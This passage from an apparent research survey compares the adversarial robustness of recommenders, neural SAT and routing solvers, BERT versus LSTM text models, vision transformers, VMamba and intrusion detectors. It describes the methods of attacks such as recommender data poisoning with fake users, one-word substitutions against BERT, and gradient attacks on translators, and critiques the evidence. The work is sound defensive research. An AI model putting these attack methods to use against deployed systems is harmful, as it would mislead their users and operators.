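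For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, and each user's loss is ½(θ − y)². Four users have the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, so training sets θ to their average, 3, and H is 1. If an attacker changes the 2 to a 6, the gradient of that user's loss falls by 4, from 1 to −3. Dividing 4 by H and by the number of users gives an estimated increase of 1, which moves θ to 4. Retraining gives the same answer, since the new average is 16/4. For a neural network, the estimate is approximate.

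The attack tries appending every item in the catalogue to every user's history, which gives 20.6 million candidates per round of additions on ML-1M. It then keeps the most influential item for each user. The selection rule, as written by Du and colleagues, picks the item with the largest influence in either direction, so it could also choose items that push the target down the ranking.

They tested the same four recommenders, adding two items per user on ML-1M and one on Beauty. The last column shows the percentage of users whose real next film was in the top ten.

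| Recommender | Promoted item, ML-1M | Promoted item, Beauty | Real next film in top ten, ML-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM (recurrent) | 0.06 → 0.27 | 0.07 → 0.26 | 65.4 → 61.7 |
| SASRec | 0.07 → 0.30 | 0.07 → 0.32 | 66.3 → 60.4 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.06 → 0.24 | 0.06 → 0.18 | 69.7 → 54.5 |
| Locker | 0.07 → 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 65.8 → 60.2 |

SASRec was the most vulnerable on these two datasets, but across all five the promoted item's score under attack was highest for NARM, followed by SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker. The 2022 attack produced the same order. The training objective may explain this order better than recurrence does, because NARM and SASRec learn by predicting the next item, while BERT4Rec and Locker learn by filling in hidden ones.

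Du and colleagues report that their attack beats the 2022 attack in every case. However, many of their scores for the older attack, including all those for Locker, are identical to the ones Yue and colleagues published for an attack without retraining. The two attacks were therefore not compared under the same conditions.

The claim that the new attack also works for unpopular items is too strong. For targets from the least popular fifth of ML-1M, the score under NARM rose only from 0.005 to 0.008. SASRec was an exception, with the score rising from 0.008 to 0.121.

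Because an attacker can rarely edit every user's history, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, limit the attack to a subset of users and a few replacements each. They also argue that influence estimates get less accurate in deeper networks, and that earlier attacks shift whole histories so much that a detector could notice. Their attack uses reinforcement learning to choose where to insert the target item, with one reward for linking the target to many different kinds of behaviour and another for keeping the altered histories statistically close to the originals. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender*, criticise attacks that pick items by embedding alone, because the resulting histories don't resemble real behaviour. Their attack also uses information about which items real users choose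 together.

### Adding fake users

An attacker can create accounts for fake users, which is easier than breaking into existing accounts. This leaves all genuine users' histories unchanged and influences the recommender only through its training data. According to *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025), the number of fake users is commonly limited to 1% of the number of real users.

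Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, measured how simple bots affect SASRec and GRU4Rec, a recurrent recommender. The bots chose items at random, preferred popular or unpopular items, or kept to one film genre, and they numbered from 1% to 20% of the real users. NDCG for real users hardly changed, but many of the items recommended to them did. On ML-1M, the lists from before and after the bots were added had a Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by distinct items across both lists) of about 0.35. Two ten-item lists that share five items score 0.33, so about half of the recommendations were new. On check-ins from Tokyo, almost all were new.

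A recommender can evidently replace much of its list without becoming less accurate, so measuring NDCG alone would not reveal this effect. Some of the change may come from retraining, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starts also produce different lists. Betello doesn't report how much such lists differ. The bots also failed to promote anything. In one film dataset, popular items made up 5.73% of recommendations without bots and 5.68% with bots that preferred them.

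Attacks that optimise their fake users need far fewer of them. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports increasing a target item's exposure with fake users making up as little as 0.05% of the total, which would be three accounts on a service the size of ML-1M. The attack connects the target to its intended audience through a trigger item. *AlignPoison* (2026) also pairs a target with a trigger, usually a popular item, in an attack on generative recommenders. The attacker can view the catalogue, query the recommender and add synthetic histories, but knows nothing about the model's weights.

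### Changing a logic problem while knowing the answer

Logic and routing problems, unlike recommendations, have provably correct answers. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, use this property to avoid the doubts about labels that affect attacks on text and graphs. They change a problem only in ways whose effect on the answer they can prove, and call such changes sound, so a wrong answer to the changed problem is due to the solver and not to a wrong label.

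One of their problems is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c)

Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in it, such as "not a", is a literal. Setting a and c to true satisfies both clauses. If an attacker adds "not b" to the second clause, the formula becomes

(a or b) and (not a or c or not b)

The same choice still works, because c is true and a clause needs only one true literal. The attacker may also delete b from the first clause, where a remains true. In a satisfiable formula, the attacker must leave every clause with at least one literal that is true in the known solution.

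An attacker can delete literals from an unsatisfiable formula, as long as no clause becomes empty, or add new clauses. Both changes can only make the formula harder to satisfy, so it stays unsatisfiable.

Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a message-passing network that represents literals and clauses as nodes. An edge joins each literal to every clause that contains it, so adding a literal to a clause means adding an edge. PGD with relaxed edges can therefore search for the most damaging changes. Attacks could change up to 5% of the literals, except for one type of attack on unsatisfiable formulas, which could increase the number of clauses by up to 25%. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

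| Variables in test formulas | No attack | Random changes | Attack | No attack, adversarial training | Attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 50.0 | 89.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 | 81.1 | 78.6 | 39.4 | 82.7 | 44.4 |

Accuracy fell most on satisfiable formulas, to below 20%. Changing 0.2% of the literals made NeuroSAT fail to recognize more than half of these formulas as satisfiable. This may be because NeuroSAT answers "unsatisfiable" unless it finds a solution, so an attacker only has to stop it from finding one. On clean formulas, the network usually settled on its answer after about 15 rounds of message passing, but on attacked ones it almost never reached the right answer.

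Sound changes guarantee a correct label but can still make a problem harder. Deleting literals from a satisfiable formula can remove some of its solutions, which might make it harder for any solver to find one. Geisler and colleagues report that the difficulty was specific to the model under attack, and the small effect of random changes also suggests this.

The adversarial training consisted of ten extra epochs with weaker attacks on 5% of the formulas. It raised accuracy under attack by four or five points, while training on 10% more ordinary formulas gave no improvement. It also raised accuracy on clean formulas with 100 to 300 variables from 64.4% to 67.0%. Geisler and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful solver can be robust without losing accuracy, because every attacked formula is a valid problem with a correct label, but NeuroSAT remained far from that ideal.

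They suspect that the network learned an easier version of the task or relied on superficial patterns in its training data. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) provides some evidence against this explanation for newer graph networks, which generalised beyond their training data when given more computation at test time. The two findings are compatible, because a network can generalise to larger random formulas and still fail on ones an attacker chose. Neural solvers are also still far less capable than conventional programs, which can handle real-world formulas with millions of variables.

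### Lengthening tours

In the travelling-salesman problem, the solver looks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Geisler and colleagues add cities to a map whose best tour they know. Placing a new city Z between cities A and B costs the detour

distance(A, Z) + distance(Z, B) − distance(A, B)

If the two cities with the smallest detour through the new city Z are already neighbours on the best tour, inserting Z between them gives the new best tour. Removing Z from any new tour leaves a tour of the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best, so every new tour is at least as long as the old best plus the smallest detour.

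For example, four cities at the corners of a square with sides of 4 have a best tour of length 16. Suppose a new city is added half a unit inside the midpoint of the bottom side. Visiting it between the two bottom corners adds 0.12 to the tour, and visiting it between any other pair of corners adds at least 0.44, so the new best tour has length 16.12.

An attack that added five cities to 20-city maps made ConvTSP, a graph convolutional solver, produce tours more than 2% longer than the best ones. A simple rule that inserts the farthest remaining city at each step produces tours with about the same excess length on ordinary maps. The attack may understate the worst case because it maximises the error in predicting which edges belong to the best tour, and a tour can contain many wrong edges and still be almost as short as the best one.

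*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger losses. Its main target was POMO, a transformer-based solver that builds a tour one city at a time. The attack uses the gradient to move the cities, with no explicit requirement that the map stay similar. The changes aren't sound in Geisler and colleagues' sense, so Zhou and colleagues compute the new best tour with Concorde, a conventional solver. The table shows the percentage by which tours of 100 cities were longer than the best tour.

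| Solver | Ordinary maps | Maps computed against the original POMO | Maps computed against the solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.144 | 35.803 | 35.803 |
| One adversarially trained copy | 0.365 | 0.390 | 0.330 |
| Three adversarially trained copies | 0.255 | 0.295 | 0.243 |
| Three copies trained together | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.217 |

On the attacked maps, POMO produced a tour almost 36% longer than the best one. LKH3, a conventional approximate solver, came within 0.002% of the best tour on the same maps, so the maps were not inherently hard.

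Training one copy on attacked maps removed nearly all of this damage but made the tours on ordinary maps longer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the longer tours to the limited capacity of a single model. In their method, each attacked map targets either one copy or whichever of the three currently does best, and a separate network selects which copy trains on which maps. At test time, all three copies solve the problem and the method keeps the shortest tour. This choice is easy because a tour's length can be measured, whereas an ensemble of classifiers can't check which member is right.

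The results in the last column may be too favourable. With the cities left in place, the single adversarially trained copy was on average 0.365% worse than the best, but under attack it was only 0.330% worse. The attack therefore seems to have made the maps easier for that solver, and a better one could do more damage. The attack did make maps harder for the three copies trained together.

Zhou and colleagues note that routing software may not face a malicious attacker, and they use "attacker" for any method that finds problems on which a solver does badly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, extend this kind of test to solvers with several goals, such as keeping a delivery route both short and fast. A user sets the weight of each goal, and the attack looks for problems that are hard under those weights.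 They measure damage by the quality of the whole set of compromises the solver offers. To defend a solver, they train it on a mixture of ordinary and attacked problems and, for each set of weights, concentrate on a nearby set where it does worst. They report that this improves results on attacked problems and on problems unlike those in training.

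## Direct comparisons between architectures

Researchers usually attack one kind of network at a time, so their results seldom show whether another kind would have withstood the attack better. Two studies from 2019 attacked both LSTMs and transformers on the same tasks, and their results appear to conflict on which are more vulnerable.

### Changing one word in a review

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained three models to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative: an LSTM with an attention layer on top, BERT, and a three-layer BERT without pre-training. They attacked 100 reviews that all three had classified correctly, and each attack could replace only one word.

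One attack tries the synonyms of each word in turn. Another picks the word with the highest or lowest attention weight and replaces it with random words. A greedy attack blanks out each word to find the one the model relies on most, then tries replacements from the whole vocabulary. A constrained version of the greedy attack looks for the replacement that least changes the model's vector for the sentence. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

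| Attack | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Synonyms | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Best attack using attention weights | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Greedy | 79 | 52 | 53 |
| Greedy, constrained | 78 | 50 | 53 |

Even with only 100 reviews, the gap between 78% and 50% is too large to be due to chance. Pre-training doesn't explain it, because BERT did about as well against the greedy attacks without pre-training.

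The attention row is a less fair comparison. The LSTM has a single attention layer just before the classifier, so its weights are a good guide to which words matter. For BERT, the attack used the average weights of the first layer, and many later layers can change what those words contribute. The greedy attack was three times as successful as the attention attack on BERT, so the attention attack was probably choosing the wrong words.

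BERT was also more robust than the LSTM on MultiNLI, an entailment dataset, where the constrained greedy attack succeeded on 75% of BERT's inputs and 95% of the LSTM's. The version of BERT without pre-training never became accurate enough to include, so pre-training could explain the gap.

Some of the successful attacks on reviews changed the text's meaning, so the model's new label wasn't an error. Human judges gave the original label to 68.8% of the texts that the constrained attack produced against BERT, but to only 52.1% of those against the LSTM, which is close to guessing. Counting only the successes where people kept the original label gives rates of roughly 34% for BERT and 41% for the LSTM. With 100 reviews, that gap could be chance. The correction is crude, since people also mislabel some unaltered reviews, but it suggests that much of the LSTM's apparent weakness came from a less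 strictly constrained attack. The constraint depends on each model's own sentence vectors, and the LSTM's evidently captured meaning less well.

Hsieh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for self-attention. When one token changes, each of the other tokens in a layer has only one attention score that changes. If the token vectors have length 1 and point evenly in all directions, then

average change in score ≤ C δ / √d

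where δ limits the size of the change to the token's vector, d is the number of entries in that vector, and C is the product of the sizes (norms) of the query and key matrices. With 768 entries, √d is about 28, so most scores should hardly move. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the change alters every later state.

The argument has gaps. Because of softmax, changing one attention score changes all the attention weights, and an attacker looks for the unusual change that moves many scores at once. Trained networks may not meet the argument's assumptions, and the vision transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues studied appear not to. Changes in a recurrent network can also fade within a few steps. Hsieh and colleagues did measure a difference in the expected direction, with the constrained attack moving the LSTM's vectors by 83% of their length on average and BERT's by 56%. However, the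 attack didn't make the same replacements in both models.

### Why two translation studies disagree

Hsieh and colleagues tried to make translation models output a chosen word by changing at most three input words. This worked on 27.5% of 200 sentences for an LSTM and 10.5% for a transformer. In another test, they put a common typing error into one random word per sentence. The LSTM's BLEU score (out of 100) fell from 25.1 to 13.4, and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0. However, they had trained the LSTM themselves on 453,000 sentence pairs, while the transformer was a public pretrained model that translated much better before any attack.

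Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trained recurrent and transformer models on the same data to translate Czech, German and French into English. Their attack uses gradients to replace up to three words, much as HotFlip does. The first of its three versions can substitute any word, and the second is limited to the original word's ten nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space. The third can only misspell the word by swapping letters inside it or repeating its last letter.

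They measure both the change to the input and the damage to the translation with chrF, which compares short runs of characters and gives a score from 0 to 100. Source similarity is the chrF score between the original and altered input. Damage is the percentage by which the attack lowers the chrF score between the model's translation and a human translation. In their tests, chrF correlated better with human ratings of similarity than BLEU did, but the correlations were only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. The table shows damage averaged over the three languages. Word-based models have one embedding per word, while subword models split rare words into pieces.

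| Allowed replacements | LSTM, words | Transformer, words | LSTM, subwords | Transformer, subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 25.5 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| Misspellings | 24.2 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 15.3 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 18.7 |

The transformers did worse than the LSTMs only with nearest neighbours. In the other two rows they did slightly better, which agrees with Hsieh and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

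Something other than architecture may also explain the nearest-neighbour result. Each model supplies its own neighbours, so the attacker chose from different words for each. The transformers' neighbours changed the input slightly more (average source similarity was about 76, compared with 78 for the LSTMs). Michel and colleagues count an attack as successful if it damages the translation more than it changes the input. By this rule, the misspellings succeeded on average against every type of model and the nearest neighbours against none. A French example replaces "pourquoi" (why) with "interrogez" (interrogate), which no translator should render as "why". Giving both models the same list of replacements would show whether the transformer is more sensitive to similar words.

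Splitting words into pieces reduced the damage from misspellings by about five points, while changing from an LSTM to a transformer reduced it by at most two. A word-based model treats every misspelling as the same unknown word, but a subword model can still recognise parts of it. Training on misspelt sentences had an even larger effect. When Michel and colleagues trained the word-based LSTM this way, the damage fell from 24.2 to 16.5, and the model still translated normal sentences almost as well as before.

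### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A strong enough attack can hide any difference between architectures. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked vision transformers (ViT) and two kinds of convolutional network, Big Transfer models (BiT) and ordinary ResNets. Unlike the ResNets, the ViT and BiT models were pre-trained on a very large image collection. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.031. The attack columns give the percentage of initially correct images that each model still classified correctly. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

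| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 99.1 | 56.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 98.7 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-164 | 93.8 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BiT appears far more robust than the other models under FGSM alone, but it loses that lead under PGD, and APGD reduces every model's accuracy to zero. None of these networks is safe at this perturbation budget, but these results don't indicate which would fail first at a smaller one.

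Transfer attacks show more differences. The next table gives the percentage of images on which an attack computed on one model fooled a second model. Where the two models have the same name, Mahmood and colleagues computed the attack on a separately trained copy.

| Attack computed on | Tested on ViT-L-16 | Tested on BiT-M-R101x3 | Tested on ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 89.6 | 44.7 | 14.8 |
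| BiT-M-R101x3 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 85.7 |

Attacks transfer well between copies of one model and poorly between different kinds of model. Architecture can't be the only reason, because attacks rarely transfer between BiT and ResNet, which are both convolutional. Attacks on ViT, a transformer, fooled BiT much more often than they fooled ResNet, possibly because ViT and BiT were pre-trained similarly. Input size also affects transfer, as attacks computed on a ViT-L for 512-pixel-wide ImageNet images fooled the 224-pixel version only 43.4% of the time.

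Mahmood and colleagues then tried to use the poor transfer as a defence, choosing at random between a transformer and a BiT model for each image. On ImageNet, attacks computed on the transformer alone fooled the BiT model 26.3% of the time, which would give an average success rate of about 63% against the defence. A white-box attacker can do better by attacking both models at once, multiplying the transformer's gradient by a map of its attention and then adding the BiT model's gradient. This attack succeeded on 91.8% of ImageNet images and 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images.

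The pair held up better against black-box attacks. Against an attack that trained a substitute model on the defence's answers, the pair kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 26 points more than a single model. It also gained 66.5 points against an attack limited to 10,000 queries per image. Part of that gain may come from the random choice, which can give the same image different answers on different queries and so disrupt the attack's search. An attacker could reduce this effect by repeating each query.

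### Visual state-space models and transformers

VMamba adapts Mamba to images by scanning them along several paths. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) compared VMamba mainly with Swin, a transformer with a similar overall layout that restricts attention to small windows. They used five steps of PGD on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, about a sixteenth of the previous study's ImageNet budget.

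Another run of the attack on VMamba left out the gradient through the step size Δ, which controls how quickly the state fades. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model size | Swin, PGD | VMamba, PGD | VMamba, PGD without the gradient through Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 7.3 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| Small | 18.3 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Base | 21.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 |

VMamba was much more accurate than Swin at every size under ordinary PGD, although their clean accuracies were within about a point of each other. Ordinary PGD uses the full gradient and should do at least as much damage as an attack that omits part of it, but it did less damage to the two larger VMambas, so it was missing adversarial examples that exist. Under the stronger partial-gradient attack, the Base model's lead over Swin shrinks from 12.2 points to 1.6, while the Small model keeps a lead of 9.5 points. A better attack on Swin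 might also lower its accuracy.

Du and colleagues interpret the result differently, describing Δ as a defence. They also report that removing the gradient through the parameter A changed nothing, and suggest that PGD struggles to estimate this gradient. A simpler explanation is that A doesn't depend on the image. Mamba computes Δ and the other two parameters from the input but learns A as a constant, so no gradient can reach the pixels through it.

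In a patch attack on one of an image's 196 tiles, VMamba-B kept 59.7% accuracy and Swin-B kept 43.7%. Transformers differed far more from each other, with a small ViT at 0.1% and Swin-S at 52.6%, so features such as Swin's windows may matter more here than the choice between attention and a state-space layer. When Du and colleagues blanked out parts of images at random, VMamba did better than Swin with scattered pixels missing but worse with whole tiles missing.

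Adversarial examples transferred weakly between VMamba-S and Swin-S in both directions. PGD examples from VMamba-S lowered Swin-S's accuracy from 83.2% to 69.7%, and examples from Swin-S lowered VMamba-S's from 83.5% to 76.1%. Examples from DeiT-S, a transformer with a different layout, lowered VMamba-S's accuracy only to 79.6%. Du and colleagues attribute the stronger transfer from Swin-S to the similar layouts of VMamba and Swin. The attack budget was very small, so these low transfer rates are weak evidence of how well larger attacks would transfer.

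### Intrusion detectors with misleading names

A recent comparison uses a much larger sample, but its models don't match their labels. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 246,283 network traffic records. The budget ε is the maximum change to each feature, in standard deviations. The table shows percentage accuracy.

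| Attack | "Convolutional" network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 26.8 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 26.9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 26.6 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

Raj and colleagues recommend convolutional networks on this evidence, but the network they call convolutional has six fully connected layers and no convolutions. The LSTM receives all 30 features in a single time step, so it has no earlier state to use. The experiment therefore compares two feedforward networks, one of which has gates. Which network does better also depends on the budget, since the LSTM is slightly ahead at 0.05 and 0.1.

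The forest's accuracy collapses even though the attacks on it were computed on the "convolutional" network and then transferred. It hardly changes with the budget and is close to the 26.9% the forest would get by calling all traffic harmless. Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the sharp thresholds in decision trees. Another possible cause is the choice of features, which include the time of each record and an identification number. If the attacks in the dataset happened at particular times, a tree could learn those times instead of signs of an attack. If the standard deviation of the times were one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would shift a record by 14 minutes, enough to move it out of a short attack session. Removing these two features would test this explanation.

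Raj and colleagues also report CLEVER, a robustness measure that normally estimates how small a change could fool a model. They instead calculate it as the average distance between records of the same class. This doesn't involve the model, so it can't help compare architectures.

*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* makes a better-matched comparison by training an LSTM and a GRU on real sequences of traffic records with the same preprocessing. Their clean accuracies were 96.14% and 96.15%, and FGSM reduced the LSTM's to 60.94%. The two recurrent networks are similar, so comparing them reveals little about recurrence itself.

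González-Ramos, Abril and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness evaluation of hybrid CNN-LSTM-transformer NIDS on evolving threats*, combine convolutional, LSTM and transformer layers in a single detector and attack it with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at budgets up to 0.05. The detector distinguished network attacks from harmless traffic with 94.2% accuracy on a standard test set without adversarial changes. To find the weak component in such a hybrid, researchers would need to remove one kind of layer at a time and repeat the attack. González-Ramos and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the attack budget. Such plots would also reveal changes in ranking like the one between Raj and colleagues' two networks.

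### A success rate of 0%

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* reports that TextFooler fooled BERT in 93.75% of attempts, while BERT-Attack never fooled RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pre-training. The RoBERTa result rests on only seven texts, because the attack skipped 13 of the 20 test inputs that the model had already got wrong. With no successes in seven attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 35%, so the difference between these two models, which have nearly the same architecture, may be smaller than reported. The paper's summary of results also gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would mean only four attempts if the sample was the same size.

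BERT and Flan-T5 performed poorly even before any attack. BERT classified only 48% of film-review sentences correctly, no better than guessing between two labels. Attacks on it had a 0% success rate, but this may be because the model wasn't working properly. A model that gives the same answer to every input would have low clean accuracy, and no attack could change its answer. Attacks on Flan-T5, a model that generates text, also had a 0% success rate, and its clean accuracy was 35%.

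The attacks also differed, with RoBERTa tested only against BERT-Attack and Flan-T5 only against TextFooler. When Hou and colleagues attacked both BERT and RoBERTa with TextFooler, RoBERTa did worse.

The same architecture can give different results after different training. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) fine-tunes models on one dataset and then on another before attacking them. For BERT on one target dataset, the word-substitution attack A2T had a success rate of 25.4% without the earlier fine-tuning and 19.0% or 33.0% with it, depending on the earlier dataset. The success rate of another attack, TextFooler, stayed between 64.1% and 66.7%. The study also covers a larger BERT and RoBERTa, but comparing these models isolates the effect of size or architecture only if their earlier training is the same.

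### How to isolate the effect of architecture

A fairer experiment would compare three versions of one network that differ only in the layer that passes information between tokens: attention, an LSTM or a state-space layer. All versions would have the same tokeniser and training data, and about the same number of parameters. Researchers would put equal effort into tuning each version, because settings that suit a transformer may not suit an LSTM. They would also train each version several times from different random starts to see how much robustness varies by chance.

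Pre-training needs its own comparison. Hsieh and colleagues' results for the constrained greedy attack fill three of the four necessary cells:

| Layer | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78% | not tested |
| Self-attention | 53% | 50% |

Pre-training hardly affected BERT under this attack, but it might help an LSTM more, and the comparison did not include a pre-trained LSTM. Jin and colleagues did not test one either, so architecture alone may not explain why BERT usually resisted TextFooler better than an LSTM did. Differences in instruction tuning similarly make it hard to isolate the effect of architecture when comparing Mamba with SmolLM3.

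When models differ in clean accuracy, ranking them by robust accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by attack success rate. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 45% and another's from 80% to 42%. The first model has higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on 53% of the inputs that model originally classified correctly, compared with 48% for the second. Reporting both measures reveals this difference. Testing only inputs that all models classify correctly gives them the same starting accuracy, but it leaves out the harder inputs. If a model barely beats guessing, as Pythia did in the comparison with Mamba, neither measure is very useful.

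The attacker should have the same options against every model. For text, that means counting changes in words instead of tokens, taking replacements from one fixed list, and checking meaning with a separate model or human judges. A second test should let the attacker adapt to each architecture, since a search method that works well on one may work poorly on another. Researchers can then count an input as broken if any attack succeeds. They should also increase the number of steps or queries until the results stop changing, and check that random search never does better than the attack. The graph transformer SAN, for example, looked robust partly because the search was poor. The attack budgets should cover a range in which the models' accuracies differ, instead of one that reduces them all to zero.

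The sample also has to be large enough. If attacks succeed about half the time, a comparison with 100 inputs per model has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to five points takes nearly 800 inputs per model, or fewer if researchers use the same inputs for both models and analyse the results in pairs.

If a difference remains, researchers could look for the computation responsible by replacing the attacked network's attention weights or hidden states with those from the clean input, one layer at a time, and checking when the correct answer returns. Shen and colleagues did something similar, but replaced all of BERT's attention weights at once. Repeating the layer-by-layer test on an LSTM's hidden states would show whether the two networks fail at comparable points.
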